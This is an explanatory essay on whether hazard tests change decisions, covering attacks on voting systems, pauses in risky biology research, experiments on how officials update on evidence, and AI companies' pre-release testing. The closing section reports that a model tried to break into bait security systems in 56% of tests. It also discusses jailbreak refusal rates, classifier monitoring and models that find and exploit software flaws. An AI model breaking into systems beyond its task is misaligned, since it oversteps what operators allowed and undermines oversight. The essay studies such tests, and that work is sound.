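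Nedap's machines lasted another year. Two commissions strongly criticised the government's management of voting technology. On 27 September 2007 the government announced that it would withdraw the rules under which it had approved the machines. Four days later, a district court cancelled the approval of Nedap's machines in a case the campaigners had brought. *Netherlands* (2013), by NDI, an American institute that supports democracy abroad, gives this sequence. The Register (2007) reported that the government's main complaint was the lack of a paper trail.

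The machines had never had a paper trail, so the campaign probably explains why the government began to treat the lack of one as a serious fault. Wider public alarm is a less likely explanation, since *The Netherlands Parliamentary Elections*, a report by OSCE/ODIHR's international observers, found a high level of confidence in the November 2006 vote. To get Nedap's machines removed, the campaigners needed the commissions and the court as well as the broadcast. Dutch voters were still marking paper ballots in the parliamentary election of October 2025.

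### Switzerland and Estonia

In February 2019 Swiss Post invited the public to spend a month attacking a new version of its online voting system, and offered prizes. About 3,000 people signed up, and none broke into the electronic ballot box. Meanwhile, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague examined the source code. They found that an insider could alter votes and still produce the mathematical proof meant to show that no votes had been altered. Swiss Post replied that an attacker would first need control of its secured computers. The researchers then found another flaw, which also affected the version that four cantons were already using.

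Swiss Post suspended that version before the national vote in May and withdrew it that summer. It then developed a revised system, published the code and paid outsiders who found faults. The federal government allowed three cantons to try the revised system with a limited share of voters in 2023, and a fourth joined in 2024.

Estonia has allowed online voting since 2005. In May 2014, shortly before a European Parliament election, Halderman and other researchers published a critique of its system. Some of them had observed the previous year's local elections, and they had attacked a copy of the system in a laboratory. They showed how malicious software could change votes on a voter's computer or on the server, and urged Estonia to stop online voting. Election officials replied that such attacks were not practical against a real election with its safeguards, and went ahead with it.

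The officials could point to real differences from Washington. Estonians have national identity cards with chips, and a witness at the D.C. hearing said these allowed some protections that Americans lacked. Estonians can also vote again, which cancels the earlier vote, and check by phone that the server received their choice. But nobody had tested those safeguards against a determined government, and years without a detected attack could not show that they would work, for the reason SERVE's critics had given. Estonia later redesigned the system so that auditors could check the count. In the 2023 parliamentary election, about half of all voters voted online.

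### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who invited the test? | Before deployment? | Paper as a substitute? | How invested were officials? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERVE, 2004 | The Pentagon's voting office (review only) | Yes | Yes, by post | $22 million spent, no votes cast | Cancelled |
| Netherlands, 2006 | Nobody | No | Yes, at polling stations | Heavily: most votes used the machines | Withdrew the machines by October 2007 |
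| Washington, D.C., 2010 | The election board | Yes, by days | Yes, by post | Lightly: a pilot for about 1,000 voters | Cancelled online return, kept email and fax |
| Estonia, 2014 | Nobody | No | Yes, at polling stations | Heavily: online voting since 2005 | Continued |
| Switzerland, 2019 | Swiss Post and the authorities | New version yes, older version no | Yes, by post or in person | Fairly heavily: years of trials | Halted, then returned with a revised system |

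Officials halted all three systems that they had opened to outside scrutiny, and one of the two that they had not. The exception was Estonia, which kept its system. This is weak evidence that inviting an attack makes officials more likely to halt a system. If Estonia kept its system for an unrelated reason, there was still a two in five chance that the exception would be one of the uninvited cases. Officials who invite an attack may also be more willing to cancel in the first place, in which case the invitation reflects their willingness and does little to increase it.

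Paper ballots were available in every case, so their availability cannot explain why Estonia kept its system. These cases also don't show what officials would do if they had no other way to hold an election. The Netherlands abandoned its voting machines despite heavy investment, but the commissions and the court that judged the machines had not chosen them.

Halderman took part in the Washington and Estonian attacks, both of which showed that an intruder could change votes. The Washington board was still deciding whether to accept votes online and could drop the plan by switching off one part of a website, whereas Estonia would have had to withdraw a voting method that nearly a third of voters used in that month's election.

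## Hazard studies in biology: recombinant DNA, bird flu and mirror life

Halderman's team could take over a voting system, but only officials could decide not to use it. Biologists who think an experiment is too dangerous can often decline to do it, though their careers and grants may depend on going ahead. Since the 1970s, biologists have raised alarms about moving genes between species, making bird flu spread more easily, and building bacteria that are mirror images of natural ones. Each time, some of the people able to do the work stopped, at least for a while.

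### The experiment Paul Berg postponed

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different sources, often different species. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to a monkey virus called SV40, which causes tumours in hamsters and had contaminated some batches of polio vaccine. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

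Mertz described the plan that June at a summer course in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might spread cancer-causing genes among people, and telephoned Berg. Berg asked other scientists for their opinions and in the autumn postponed the part of the experiment that involved *E. coli*, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Berg had at first seen no real danger, but that Mertz was uneasy about genetic engineering and told him she would not continue. An argument unsupported by any test or calculation had stopped the experiment within months. Stopping was easier because Berg needed nobody's permission and could continue with other work on the virus.

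In January 1973 about 100 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, for the first systematic review of the evidence on tumour viruses. They found no evidence that any known virus caused cancer in people, and the available information did not suggest any change in cancer rates among the several million people who had received contaminated vaccine. But the review covered existing viruses, and new techniques would soon let biologists make organisms that nobody had studied.

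### The pause and the rules

By the summer of 1973 biologists could cut DNA at chosen points and join the pieces easily. Scientists at a conference that June voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy put Paul Berg in charge of the study. In July 1974 his committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could multiply by itself. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that scientists universally observed the pause.

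About 150 scientists returned to Asilomar in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the pause without strict rules, and Maxine Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked which members of the panel proposing the strictest rules had handled germs that cause epidemics. The panel members admitted they had too little experience. On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists about lawsuits and government regulation, which Fredrickson thinks made them more determined to reach their own agreement. The next day, only four or five people voted against a statement that let most work resume with safeguards.

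The main principle of *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) was that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The statement described four levels of containment, from ordinary hospital laboratory practice to rooms with air locks and compulsory showers. It also called for weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. It said that some experiments should still wait, including work with genes from highly dangerous germs and any culture of more than 10 litres that could make a harmful product.

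An invented example shows why volume matters. Suppose that one weakened bacterium in 100 million survives outside the laboratory, and that each millilitre of culture holds a billion bacteria:

survivors = bacteria spilled × share that survive

Spilling one millilitre would leave about 10 living bacteria, but spilling 10 litres would leave about 100,000.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the conference. It issued full guidelines in the summer of 1976. Talbot explains in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the guidelines combined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, with three grades of weakened bacteria, and prohibited some experiments.

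### The evidence that relaxed them

The first rules soon looked too strict. In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a dangerous germ. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, concedes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the molecular biologists who wrote the rules should have consulted specialists in infection, as Anderson's question had suggested. In December 1978 the NIH lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted some entirely. It then revised the rules about every three months.

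The relaxation could have come sooner. The 1976 guidelines included no procedure for changing them, so they stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years. Fredrickson writes in the preface to his memoir that the Asilomar restrictions had made it harder to find out what the risks were. In the book's foreword, LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the NIH's advisory committee, estimates that the episode delayed research by two or three years at most.

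Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH tested the danger directly by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposing animals to the bacteria. An opponent sued to stop them in May 1977, and the court refused in March 1978. The lawsuit might have prevented an experiment that could have supported the opponents' case, but people who feared such bacteria thought it was reckless to make them at all. Mice that received the living bacteria did not become infected.

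Critics thought the scientists had designed the risk experiments to reassure the public. Grist quotes a transcript in which one participant says that using known disease germs would make more scientific sense but take them in the wrong direction politically. Another calls the task "molecular politics, not molecular biology". These remarks are a good reason to doubt that the tests covered the worst cases. Grist also relays the historian Susan Wright's complaint that some animals developed tumours and that no major journal published the result. The claim about journals seems to be wrong, because Rowe, Martin and their colleagues reported tumour tests in hamsters in *Science* in 1979.

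Stronger evidence had accumulated by 1995. Berg and Singer point out that scientists had by then done millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. This is convincing evidence that ordinary gene-splicing is safe, but it is much less convincing for deliberately adding dangerous genes to germs that already cause disease. It also doesn't show that the pause was a mistake, since nobody had this evidence in 1974.

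### What the scientists left out

During the 1975 conference, a group called Science for the People circulated a letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the work alone. Time's *Doomsday* quotes someone who made a similar point by joking that "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade". The group wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say, but the conference never formally discussed the letter.

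A review in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, provided a partial check on whether scientists' self-interest had made the rules too lax. In 1976 the city suspended the riskier experiments and appointed a review board that included a heating-oil dealer, a nurse and a social worker. None of them had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules, with a few additions. The outsiders reached nearly the same answer as the scientists, though they had learned much of what they knew from scientists.

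*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, concludes from such local reviews that self-policing was a small part of a much larger process. That is fair for the rules as a whole, but scientists started the pause before any government had acted.

Critics also object to Asilomar's agenda. The historian Charles Weiner, whom GMWatch quotes, wrote that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends" of genetic engineering. Berg and Singer reply that they left ethics out deliberately, because time was short and applications such as altering human genes were speculative.

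Their defence is weaker for biological weapons. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), the organisers expected the subject to provoke alarmist overreactions, and ruled it out because they said the 1972 convention already covered it. In an email quoted in *Spineless again*, a blog post by the campaign group Biosafety Now, Wright says she thinks the organisers had to exclude military and industrial uses to protect an earlier decision to rely on voluntary controls. Either way, the convention was a poor reason to drop the subject, because it didn't provide for inspections. When a Soviet delegate declared at the end of the meeting that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community, his government was secretly enlarging its weapons programme.

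Commercial interests were also growing. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the pause. The South Seattle Emerald article expresses doubt that scientists could repeat Asilomar now that nearly everyone involved has so much money at stake.

### Bird flu

By the end of 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. Some virologists doubted that it could ever do so easily. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both with NIH funding, tested this by making altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

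The results were the best evidence yet that H5N1 could cause a pandemic, but the experiments also created a new way for one to start. Nobody could reliably predict from a virus's genes how it would spread, so the researchers had to make a virus that spread to show that it was possible. Burning a circuit board at Sandia did not make a bomb more likely to explode, but Fouchier and Kawaoka now had viruses that might escape and papers that might help someone else make them.

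In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, asked that the two papers appear without the details needed to repeat the work. The next month 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause, which they extended to about a year. In March 2012 the board reversed itself. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 for Fouchier's.

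The reversal came partly because the revised papers made clearer that the viruses were less deadly to ferrets than early reports had implied. Supporters of publication also argued that the details would help health agencies spot dangerous changes in wild viruses, and officials had no workable way to share those details only with people who needed them. By then the board could affect only what the journals printed. Refusing to fund the experiments would have prevented the danger, but funders would have had to judge that danger without the results.

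In October 2014, the American government began a broader pause, stopping new funding for work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Laboratory accidents probably influenced this decision more than the ferret experiments did. That summer, workers at the Centers for Disease Control may have been exposed to live anthrax, and the agency disclosed that it had sent another laboratory a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1.

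Two months after the pause began, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby published an estimate of the danger:

chance of a pandemic = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it spreads worldwide

They took the first figure, 0.2% per laboratory per year, from accident records and the second, 5% to 60%, from models of epidemics. Multiplying them gives a yearly pandemic risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% for each laboratory. Fouchier answered that his own laboratory's precautions reduced the risk to less than one pandemic in 33 billion years, which is more than three million times lower.

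Fouchier was right that accident records from other laboratories might overstate the risk in his. But he got his very low estimate by multiplying the effects of many precautions, a method that is reliable only if the precautions fail independently. The contaminated flu sample shows how they can fail together, since people who think a virus is mild will relax several precautions at once. Fouchier also had an interest in a low estimate, while Lipsitch and Inglesby were already campaigning against such experiments.

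The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for such proposals. The department later let both teams resume. In May 2025, after years of argument over whether covid had escaped from a laboratory, President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for such dangerous research.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, though chemists can make mirror-image proteins and stretches of DNA. Some biologists hoped to eventually build a whole mirror cell.

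In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria, and published a 299-page technical report. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules and destroy them with enzymes that fit those shapes. The viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria also depend on shape. A mirror bacterium might therefore escape most immune defences and predators. It could still feed on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. The scientists concluded that such bacteria might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with little to stop them.

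The scientists published this hazard study when they thought mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away and would need large investments. They recommended that nobody create the bacteria without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders not support work toward that goal. As with the SERVE voting project, the burden of proof fell on the people who wanted to proceed.

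Several of the 38 had hoped to make mirror cells. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had received government funding to work towards one, but gave up the work. Her decision is good evidence that the analysis persuaded people with something to lose, though they had less to lose than Fouchier and Kawaoka. They had no working organism to abandon, and the warning did not oppose making mirror-image molecules for drugs, so they could continue doing that.

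Sceptics reply that the danger is too remote to justify restrictions. A mirror bacterium might grow slowly on the few nutrients it could use, or fail to invade bodies it had not evolved to infect. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image enzymes in China, has argued that alarm about mirror organisms should not stop useful work on mirror molecules. Researchers can test parts of the argument safely, for example by checking how immune cells respond to mirror proteins. But these tests could not show that a complete organism would be harmless, so the condition set in the warning may be impossible to meet. That is acceptable while mirror bacteria have few foreseeable benefits. The remoteness of the danger is also a reason to act early, before companies or careers depend on the technology.

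A meeting in February 2025 marked Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that its themes included biological weapons and synthetic cells. Later that year UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror life. As of 2026, restraint still depends mainly on voluntary commitments by scientists and funders. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits making any microbe as a weapon, whatever its origin, but does not prohibit civilian research. Promises not to build mirror bacteria are also untested, because nobody who made one has yet been able to build them.

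### Can a warning create the danger?

Public warnings may give ideas to people who want to cause harm. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, reportedly wrote in a memo that his side had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying they were easy to make. The journalist Alan Cullison found the memo on a computer he bought in Kabul in 2001. Al-Qaeda then recruited scientists and set up a laboratory in Afghanistan, though it is not known to have produced a usable weapon.

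The memo is one man's account of where an idea came from, and terrorists can find the idea without help. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, had sprayed a harmless strain of anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993. Still, Zawahiri had no obvious reason to lie to a colleague, and his memo is a good argument against officials announcing that a weapon is cheap and easy to make. The mirror-life scientists said that mirror bacteria would be difficult and expensive to make.

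Keeping quiet about a hazard also carries risks. Biologists were already working openly towards mirror cells, and would probably have continued if nobody had explained the danger. Withholding research can also signal its importance. According to the Issues in Science and Technology article, the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed when American journals began to hold back papers on nuclear fission around 1940. They took this as confirmation that a bomb might be possible and pressed Moscow to take the matter seriously.

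The mirror-life warning may also discourage governments from wanting mirror bacteria as a weapon, because they could not keep the bacteria away from their own people and crops. That risk would not deter a group that wanted to kill indiscriminately, but such a group would probably lack the money and expertise to build a mirror bacterium while it remains so difficult.

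## Experiments on whether evidence changes officials' decisions

Experimenters can test whether evidence changes officials' decisions by giving it to some officials and not to others, chosen at random. If the groups are large enough, any later difference between them probably comes from the evidence. Nixon's 1969 decision to give up biological weapons can't be tested this way, because nobody can rerun his review without Meselson's papers to see whether he would have decided the same.

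Experiments with mayors, city councillors and aid officials have mostly tested whether evidence leads them to adopt something useful, such as a better letter to taxpayers. None of these officials had to give up a weapon or product that their organisation had spent years building. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how officials take in findings than of how often a warning would stop a deployment.

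### How far officials change their minds

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors, how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. Each official heard where a real study of such a programme had taken place and how large it was, and could bid for its result with lottery tickets. They bid about $36 worth on average. Those who saw the result then gave a new estimate, which on average followed a simple rule:

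new estimate = old estimate + w × (study's result − old estimate)

Here w is the weight the official gave to the study, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for accepting it completely. The average was about 0.32. At that weight, an official who expected a gain of 10 points and then read a study that found a gain of 4 would lower the estimate to about 8. Officials gave more weight to larger studies, but roughly a quarter of officials did not change their estimates at all.

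Supporters of a dangerous capability will give it up only if they accept bad news about it. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials discounted disappointing results, but Vivalt and Coville did find signs of this in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023). They questioned 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21% were policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. The policymakers expected more from aid programmes than the researchers did and were surer of their expectations, though they knew less about the programmes.

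Participants estimated how much an imaginary programme would raise school enrolment, then saw results two percentage points better or worse than they had expected. In one comparison, they gave good news 0.17 more weight than bad news. When the researchers kept only answers with weights between 0 and 1, the gap fell to 0.08, which could be due to chance.

The two teams disagree less than it seems. Hjort and colleagues estimate the extra weight on good news at 0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.13 either way, while Vivalt and Coville estimate it at 0.17, with a margin of about 0.12. A bias of around 0.1 would fit both results. Leaders with that bias would be somewhat slow to accept a bad test result, but they would still respond to it.

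Vivalt and Coville also had 308 participants divide a small amount of real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research. The researchers promised to carry out one randomly chosen person's decision. When the estimates for cash transfers were one percentage point higher, participants gave cash transfers about 7 percentage points more of the money. When the estimates had wider margins of error, they gave cash transfers about 8 points less. So the evidence changed a real decision, though the participants had no stake in either programme.

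### Figures that support the other side

Danish politicians often argue about whether public bodies or private firms should provide public services. In November 2014, researchers showed Danish city councillors invented figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools and asked which school did better. The councillors had to work out from the numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied parents that 84% were satisfied at one school and 75% at the other. In total, 954 councillors took part in this test or a similar one about road maintenance.

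When the researchers called the two providers A and B, about three-quarters of the councillors answered correctly. When they labelled the providers public and private, the councillors' answers depended on their politics. An estimated 84–98% of councillors whose views the figures most supported answered correctly, compared with 38–61% of those whose views the figures most contradicted. The difference in one of the four comparisons behind these estimates could be due to chance, but all four differences were in the same direction.

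In another test, the researchers varied the amount of evidence, giving councillors one, three or five sets of figures about rehabilitation centres, all favouring the same centre. When the private centre did better, the gap in correct answers between the councillors most and least sympathetic to private provision grew from 28 percentage points with one set to 50 with five. The gap grew mainly because councillors who liked the answer got it right more often, and there was no clear evidence that the others got worse.

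In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, two of the researchers, Dahlmann and Petersen, still expect evidence to change politicians' attitudes eventually, because few politicians could remain credible while denying unambiguous facts for years. The councillors also had little reason to be careful in a survey about imaginary schools. Ordinary Danes showed a similar bias, but *Motivated reasoning and policy information* reports that politicians resist attempts to correct it more than the public does.

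The Danish figures had only one correct reading. The results of a war game or a charred circuit board are more open to interpretation, so officials who want to keep a weapon should find them easier to dismiss.

### From belief to policy

At a convention in 2016, Hjort and colleagues invited 881 of 1,818 Brazilian mayors to a 45-minute session about research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Interviewers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later to ask whether they sent reminders. About 32% of the municipalities whose mayors had not been invited reported sending them.

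Keen mayors were probably more likely to attend, so comparing them with everyone else would have exaggerated the effect of the evidence. The researchers instead compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, and adjusted for attendance:

effect of attending = difference in adoption ÷ difference in attendance

Attending raised adoption by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, which implies that an invitation raised it by about four points. The margin of error on the 10.3-point estimate is about ten points either way, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice as large. The mayors might have responded just as well to a recommendation with no research behind it. Reminder letters are also cheap and uncontroversial, and they bring in money that mayors already want.

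Even officials who had helped to test a policy often did not keep it. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities had run between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments test small changes to their letters and emails. City staff had helped design the messages, which cost little, and had dealt with any political objections before the trials. The cities later adopted 27% of the tested changes:

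| Type of trial | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| New version did worse | 25% |
| New version did better, but perhaps by chance | 25% |
| New version clearly did better | 30% |
| Trial changed a message the city already sent | 67% (14 of 21) |
| Trial introduced a new message | 12% (6 of 52) |

Researchers and staff of such teams had predicted a gap in adoption of 11 percentage points between existing and new messages, but the actual gap was 55 points. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute it mainly to inertia. A city that already sends a letter has people and a routine for sending it, so improved wording easily stays in use, whereas a new letter stops when the trial ends unless someone arranges to send it again. The gap was just as large within individual cities and for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send, so neither better-run cities nor printing costs explain it. City employees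 said it would help most if leaders made adoption a priority, and that stronger evidence would be among the least helpful changes.

Nobody had randomly assigned which messages were new, so other differences may have contributed. The evidence may also have mattered more than the table suggests. Cities adopted 38% of the changes with the largest effects and 17% of those with the smallest, but with so few trials this difference could be due to chance.

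Inertia can work for or against restraint. Sandia's engineers had to persuade the Air Force to change a routine, because the unsafe bombs were already on alert. But a new weapon that needs approval before it can enter service stays out of service if no one acts.

### When a weakness is also an opportunity

In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a teenager accidentally hacks into the American nuclear command system. The film prompted Reagan to order a review of such weaknesses, and a directive the following year warned about them. But in 2017 the United States began a programme to replace old analogue command systems with digital ones, with more than $77 billion set aside for it.

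Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used a war game to test how people respond to weaknesses of this kind. They divided 580 players into 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a country in a dispute with an equally strong nuclear rival. They randomly assigned each team to one of four situations:

- The team had a cyberattack that would probably stop the rival from launching nuclear weapons.
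- The rival had such a cyberattack against the team.
- Both sides had one.
- Neither side had one.

The teams first planned their response to an uprising that the rival had stirred up in a disputed region, and then to an invasion by the rival, which was considering a nuclear strike. There were no opposing players or umpires, so every team with the same briefing faced the same problem, and nobody could blame the result on a disputed ruling, as critics of the Sigma games did.

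No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, the only teams that used them were 21% of those that had a cyberattack available and no weakness of their own, and 11% of those that had both a cyberattack and a weakness. Almost 90% of the teams with a cyberattack put their nuclear forces on alert, and many planned to follow it with air strikes or commando raids on the rival's nuclear weapons. If the four groups were about the same size, 21% is only about six teams, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Overall, 9% of teams used nuclear weapons in the second crisis, which fits the reluctance that Pauly found among senior players in Cold War games.

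Many players whose own command system was weak said the weakness had made them more cautious, often because they doubted their weapons would launch. But the comparison between teams only partly supports this explanation. Teams with no cyberattack or weakness never used nuclear weapons either, and in the first crisis 28% of each group went on alert.

Because of their own weakness, some teams took the risk of letting lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons, or planned to automate the launch, so that a cyberattack could not prevent retaliation. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the rival had attacked only the command system. A computer fault that looked like an attack could then have started a nuclear war.

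Learning of a weakness in their own system may not make leaders cautious. They may try to fix it instead of giving up the system, and the quickest fix may be more dangerous than the weakness. A weakness in an enemy's system gives them a reason to attack. Players trusted their own cyberattack more than they feared the rival's, although the briefings described the two in nearly identical terms. In the second crisis, about 30% of the teams that had no cyberattack wrote one into their plans anyway.

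The designers deliberately made the cyberattacks more powerful than real ones are likely to be. Only 27% of the players had government experience, and no player risked anything by choosing badly. The game is also a poor model of dangers that neither side could use against the other, such as mirror bacteria.

### Opinions about AI

Recent studies of how people respond to warnings about AI have mostly measured opinions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who attended an event at Harvard about the danger that AI could destroy humanity. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it.

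There were probably few newcomers. The paper gives odds of 512 to 1 in favour of a real shift among them. If people who changed their minds were equally likely to move either way, the chance of nine all moving up would be 1 in 512. The 60% may therefore be just nine people out of 15. The audience was also unusual. After the event, 96% of those who answered both surveys agreed that AI risk should be a global priority, compared with about 40% in a separate survey of Harvard undergraduates. There was no comparison group, and people who choose to attend such an event may be easier to persuade than others.

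People who are more worried about AI also tend to want more restrictions on it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that they were more likely to support regulation in a survey of seven countries, and *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that they were more likely to support slowing AI down or banning some kinds of it in American data from 2023. But these are correlations, and someone who dislikes AI for other reasons may both call it risky and want to restrict it. Raising people's estimates of the risk might therefore increase their support for restrictions less than the correlations suggest.

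*The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants worked with an AI system to write stories about their own lives in a future where some policy risk had come true. Compared with a short ready-made scenario, the stories made risks involving science funding and satellite cybersecurity feel closer by similar amounts (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, respectively). Policy attitudes shifted by 0.54 standard deviations on satellites but only 0.16 on science funding. A vivid demonstration of AI risk might likewise make the danger feel close without greatly changing what people want done about it.

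Researchers have polled the public about AI more often than they have polled officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which uses surveys from 2022 and 2023, identifies only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI. The earlier study asked 690 local officials mainly about adopting technologies such as self-driving cars. Local officials do not decide whether a company releases an AI model, so even a large change in their opinions could affect releases only indirectly, for example through what their governments buy.

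## Company tests of AI models and the release decisions that followed

The mayors and aid staff in those experiments mostly had nothing to lose by accepting bad news. An AI company testing its own model has spent heavily on it and may already have a launch date. It also runs most of the tests, sets most of the thresholds and makes the final decision. Companies have nonetheless delayed, restricted and cancelled models after testing them, though some of these decisions restricted less than they first seemed to.

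### From test to decision

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, after the most detailed dangerous-capability evaluation it had described in public. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model first scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws to exploit. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Experts then tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found ways to take control of both.

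OpenAI compared these results with its thresholds. A model reaches the highest cybersecurity level, called Critical, if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems;
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. Before releasing it, the company had to add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk was low enough. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, screened conversations with classifiers (separate programs that look for signs of misuse) and limited advanced hacking work to chosen testers. It also tested jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

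Refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

chance of success = 1 − 0.915ⁿ

If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success after 20 would be about 83%. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker also has to get past the classifiers and avoid losing the account. Still, the risk from repeated attempts is why companies use several layers of protection.

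OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on the model's tests and safeguards, covers alignment evaluations and dangerous capabilities in separate chapters. In one alignment evaluation, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark and left the surrounding security systems exposed as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

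Restricted access and filters can keep a dangerous ability away from people who would misuse it, but they do little about a model that oversteps its instructions while working for an honest customer. To address that problem, a company has to retrain the model or monitor what it does. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI monitors all external use in which Astra operates tools, and requires such models to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use them.

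### Delay, safeguards and restriction

OpenAI had much less evidence when it decided in February 2019 to hold back GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user gave it. It published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI had set no threshold, and GPT-2 had not failed any test. The company published larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had trained and published a copy. The delay gave researchers some time to work on detecting machine-written text, but it could not have lasted much longer.

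Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced a more measurable danger in May 2025. In one trial of Claude Opus 4, small groups of people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%:

uplift = 63 ÷ 25 ≈ 2.5

Each score had a margin of error of about 13 points. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as six. Anthropic's policy required stronger protections for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. The company had ruled this out for earlier models, but it could not tell whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Unlike NASA's managers, who had treated doubt as a reason to launch, Anthropic treated it as a reason for caution and released the model with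 the stronger protections, including classifiers for dangerous biology questions and tighter security for the model's weights.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its next big advance in hacking ability, Claude Mythos Preview. It offered the model only to technology companies and other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview turned flaws into working attacks 181 times, while an earlier Claude model had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic said its policy had not required the restriction.

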